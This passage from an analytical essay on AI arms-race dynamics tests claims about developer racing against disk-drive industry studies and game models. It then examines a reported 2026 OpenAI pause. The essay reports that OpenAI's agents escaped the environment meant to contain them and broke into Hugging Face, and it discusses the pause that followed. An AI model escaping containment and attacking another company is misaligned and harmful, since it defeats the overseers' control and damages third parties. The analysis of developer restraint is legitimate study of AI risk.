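Lerner found that firms behind the leader innovated more than the leader did. This contradicts the prediction that leaders try harder, but it fits other work by Reinganum, in which an established firm has less to gain from a new product because the product partly replaces its own sales. The pattern remained after he accounted for differences in technological opportunity and access to finance, and for firms entering and leaving the industry.

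Lerner found that the effect was weaker among firms that made drives for their own computers and in periods when many firms were entering the market. Rivalry should matter less in both cases, so the finding makes it more likely that the firms were responding to one another, and not merely that laggards had easier improvements left to make.

In the 1970s and 1980s, drive makers just behind the leaders tended to catch up, while those further behind were more likely to leave the industry. As the patent-race models predict, the followers that gave up had little chance of overtaking. But close followers competed hard, whereas Vickers's tug-of-war model predicts that they would make only a weak effort.

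AI development resembles this industry in that companies earn money from each generation of products, and a rival can overtake the leader with the next one. If the resemblance holds, a small lead won't discourage followers, and a leader that slows down should expect a close rival to pass it. This supports the part of claim 4 about closeness. It is weaker support for claim 1, because a drive maker that moved faster created no danger for its competitors, so we can't learn from it how firms would act if racing might ruin them all.

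### A pause at OpenAI

One of the 2026 pauses comes closer to that situation. That summer, OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents escaped the environment meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Axios reports. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company stopped one kind of training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It released its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, the following week.

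OpenAI paused without any agreement that its competitors would do the same. If racing were always a developer's best reply, OpenAI should have kept going, so the pause looks like evidence against claim 1. OpenAI's leaders also spoke as if full speed had become too dangerous. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, wrote in early September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer".

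But a company may have its own reasons to stop after an accident. OpenAI's agents had attacked another business, and a second attack could have led to lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation. Engineers who can't keep agents inside a test environment also can't rely on them for research. Even a company with no rivals and no concern for the public might have paused to repair its safeguards. In Domingos and Han's laboratory race, too, a player who takes a risk bears any setback, and may choose the safe move simply to protect its winnings.

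On this reading, the pause still refutes the literal version of claim 1, that a developer will race whatever happens. It doesn't refute the version that matters most to the arms-race argument, that developers won't slow down to reduce a danger everyone shares. This is because OpenAI would have been removing a danger to itself, and it could expect to keep most of the benefit.

The pause may also have been too short for OpenAI to lose its position. In the score contest in *Racing to Ruin*, better technology raises the profits of a firm that is level with its rival at a rate of 0.8. If the unit of time is a year, a firm that fell two weeks behind would earn about 3 per cent less than if it had kept up. It would accept that loss if the pause lowered its chance of ruin from another accident by a little over 3 percentage points. OpenAI halted only some of its work, so its loss may have been smaller.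 The calculation is only illustrative, but it shows that a short pause can be worthwhile for a developer that would refuse to stop for a year.

Both explanations can be true, because a pause is easier to justify as a repair when it does the company little harm. Either could be true even if OpenAI did not expect its rivals to follow.

The pause also can't show how rivals respond to restraint. OpenAI announced it on 18 August, so a competitor that learned of it from the announcement had little time to match it before the run resumed. In the terms of Fudenberg and Koh's models, the detection lag was long compared with the pause. A rival that kept going might still respond to a longer stop. If a rival slowed down, it might have been reacting to news of the attack on Hugging Face rather than to OpenAI's decision.

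The public record of pauses is also selective, because companies can choose which pauses to announce and usually leave no public record when they decide against one. Even a complete list of pauses in 2026 would therefore overstate how willing developers are to hold back, unless it also included the times they considered pausing but carried on.

A better test of claim 1 would be a pause by a company that hadn't just had an accident, lasting long enough for a rival to overtake it. If the company kept to the pause while the rival pulled ahead, the pause would be hard to explain as a repair or as a gesture that risked little. If the company resumed only because the rival hadn't stopped, that would point to a stag hunt.
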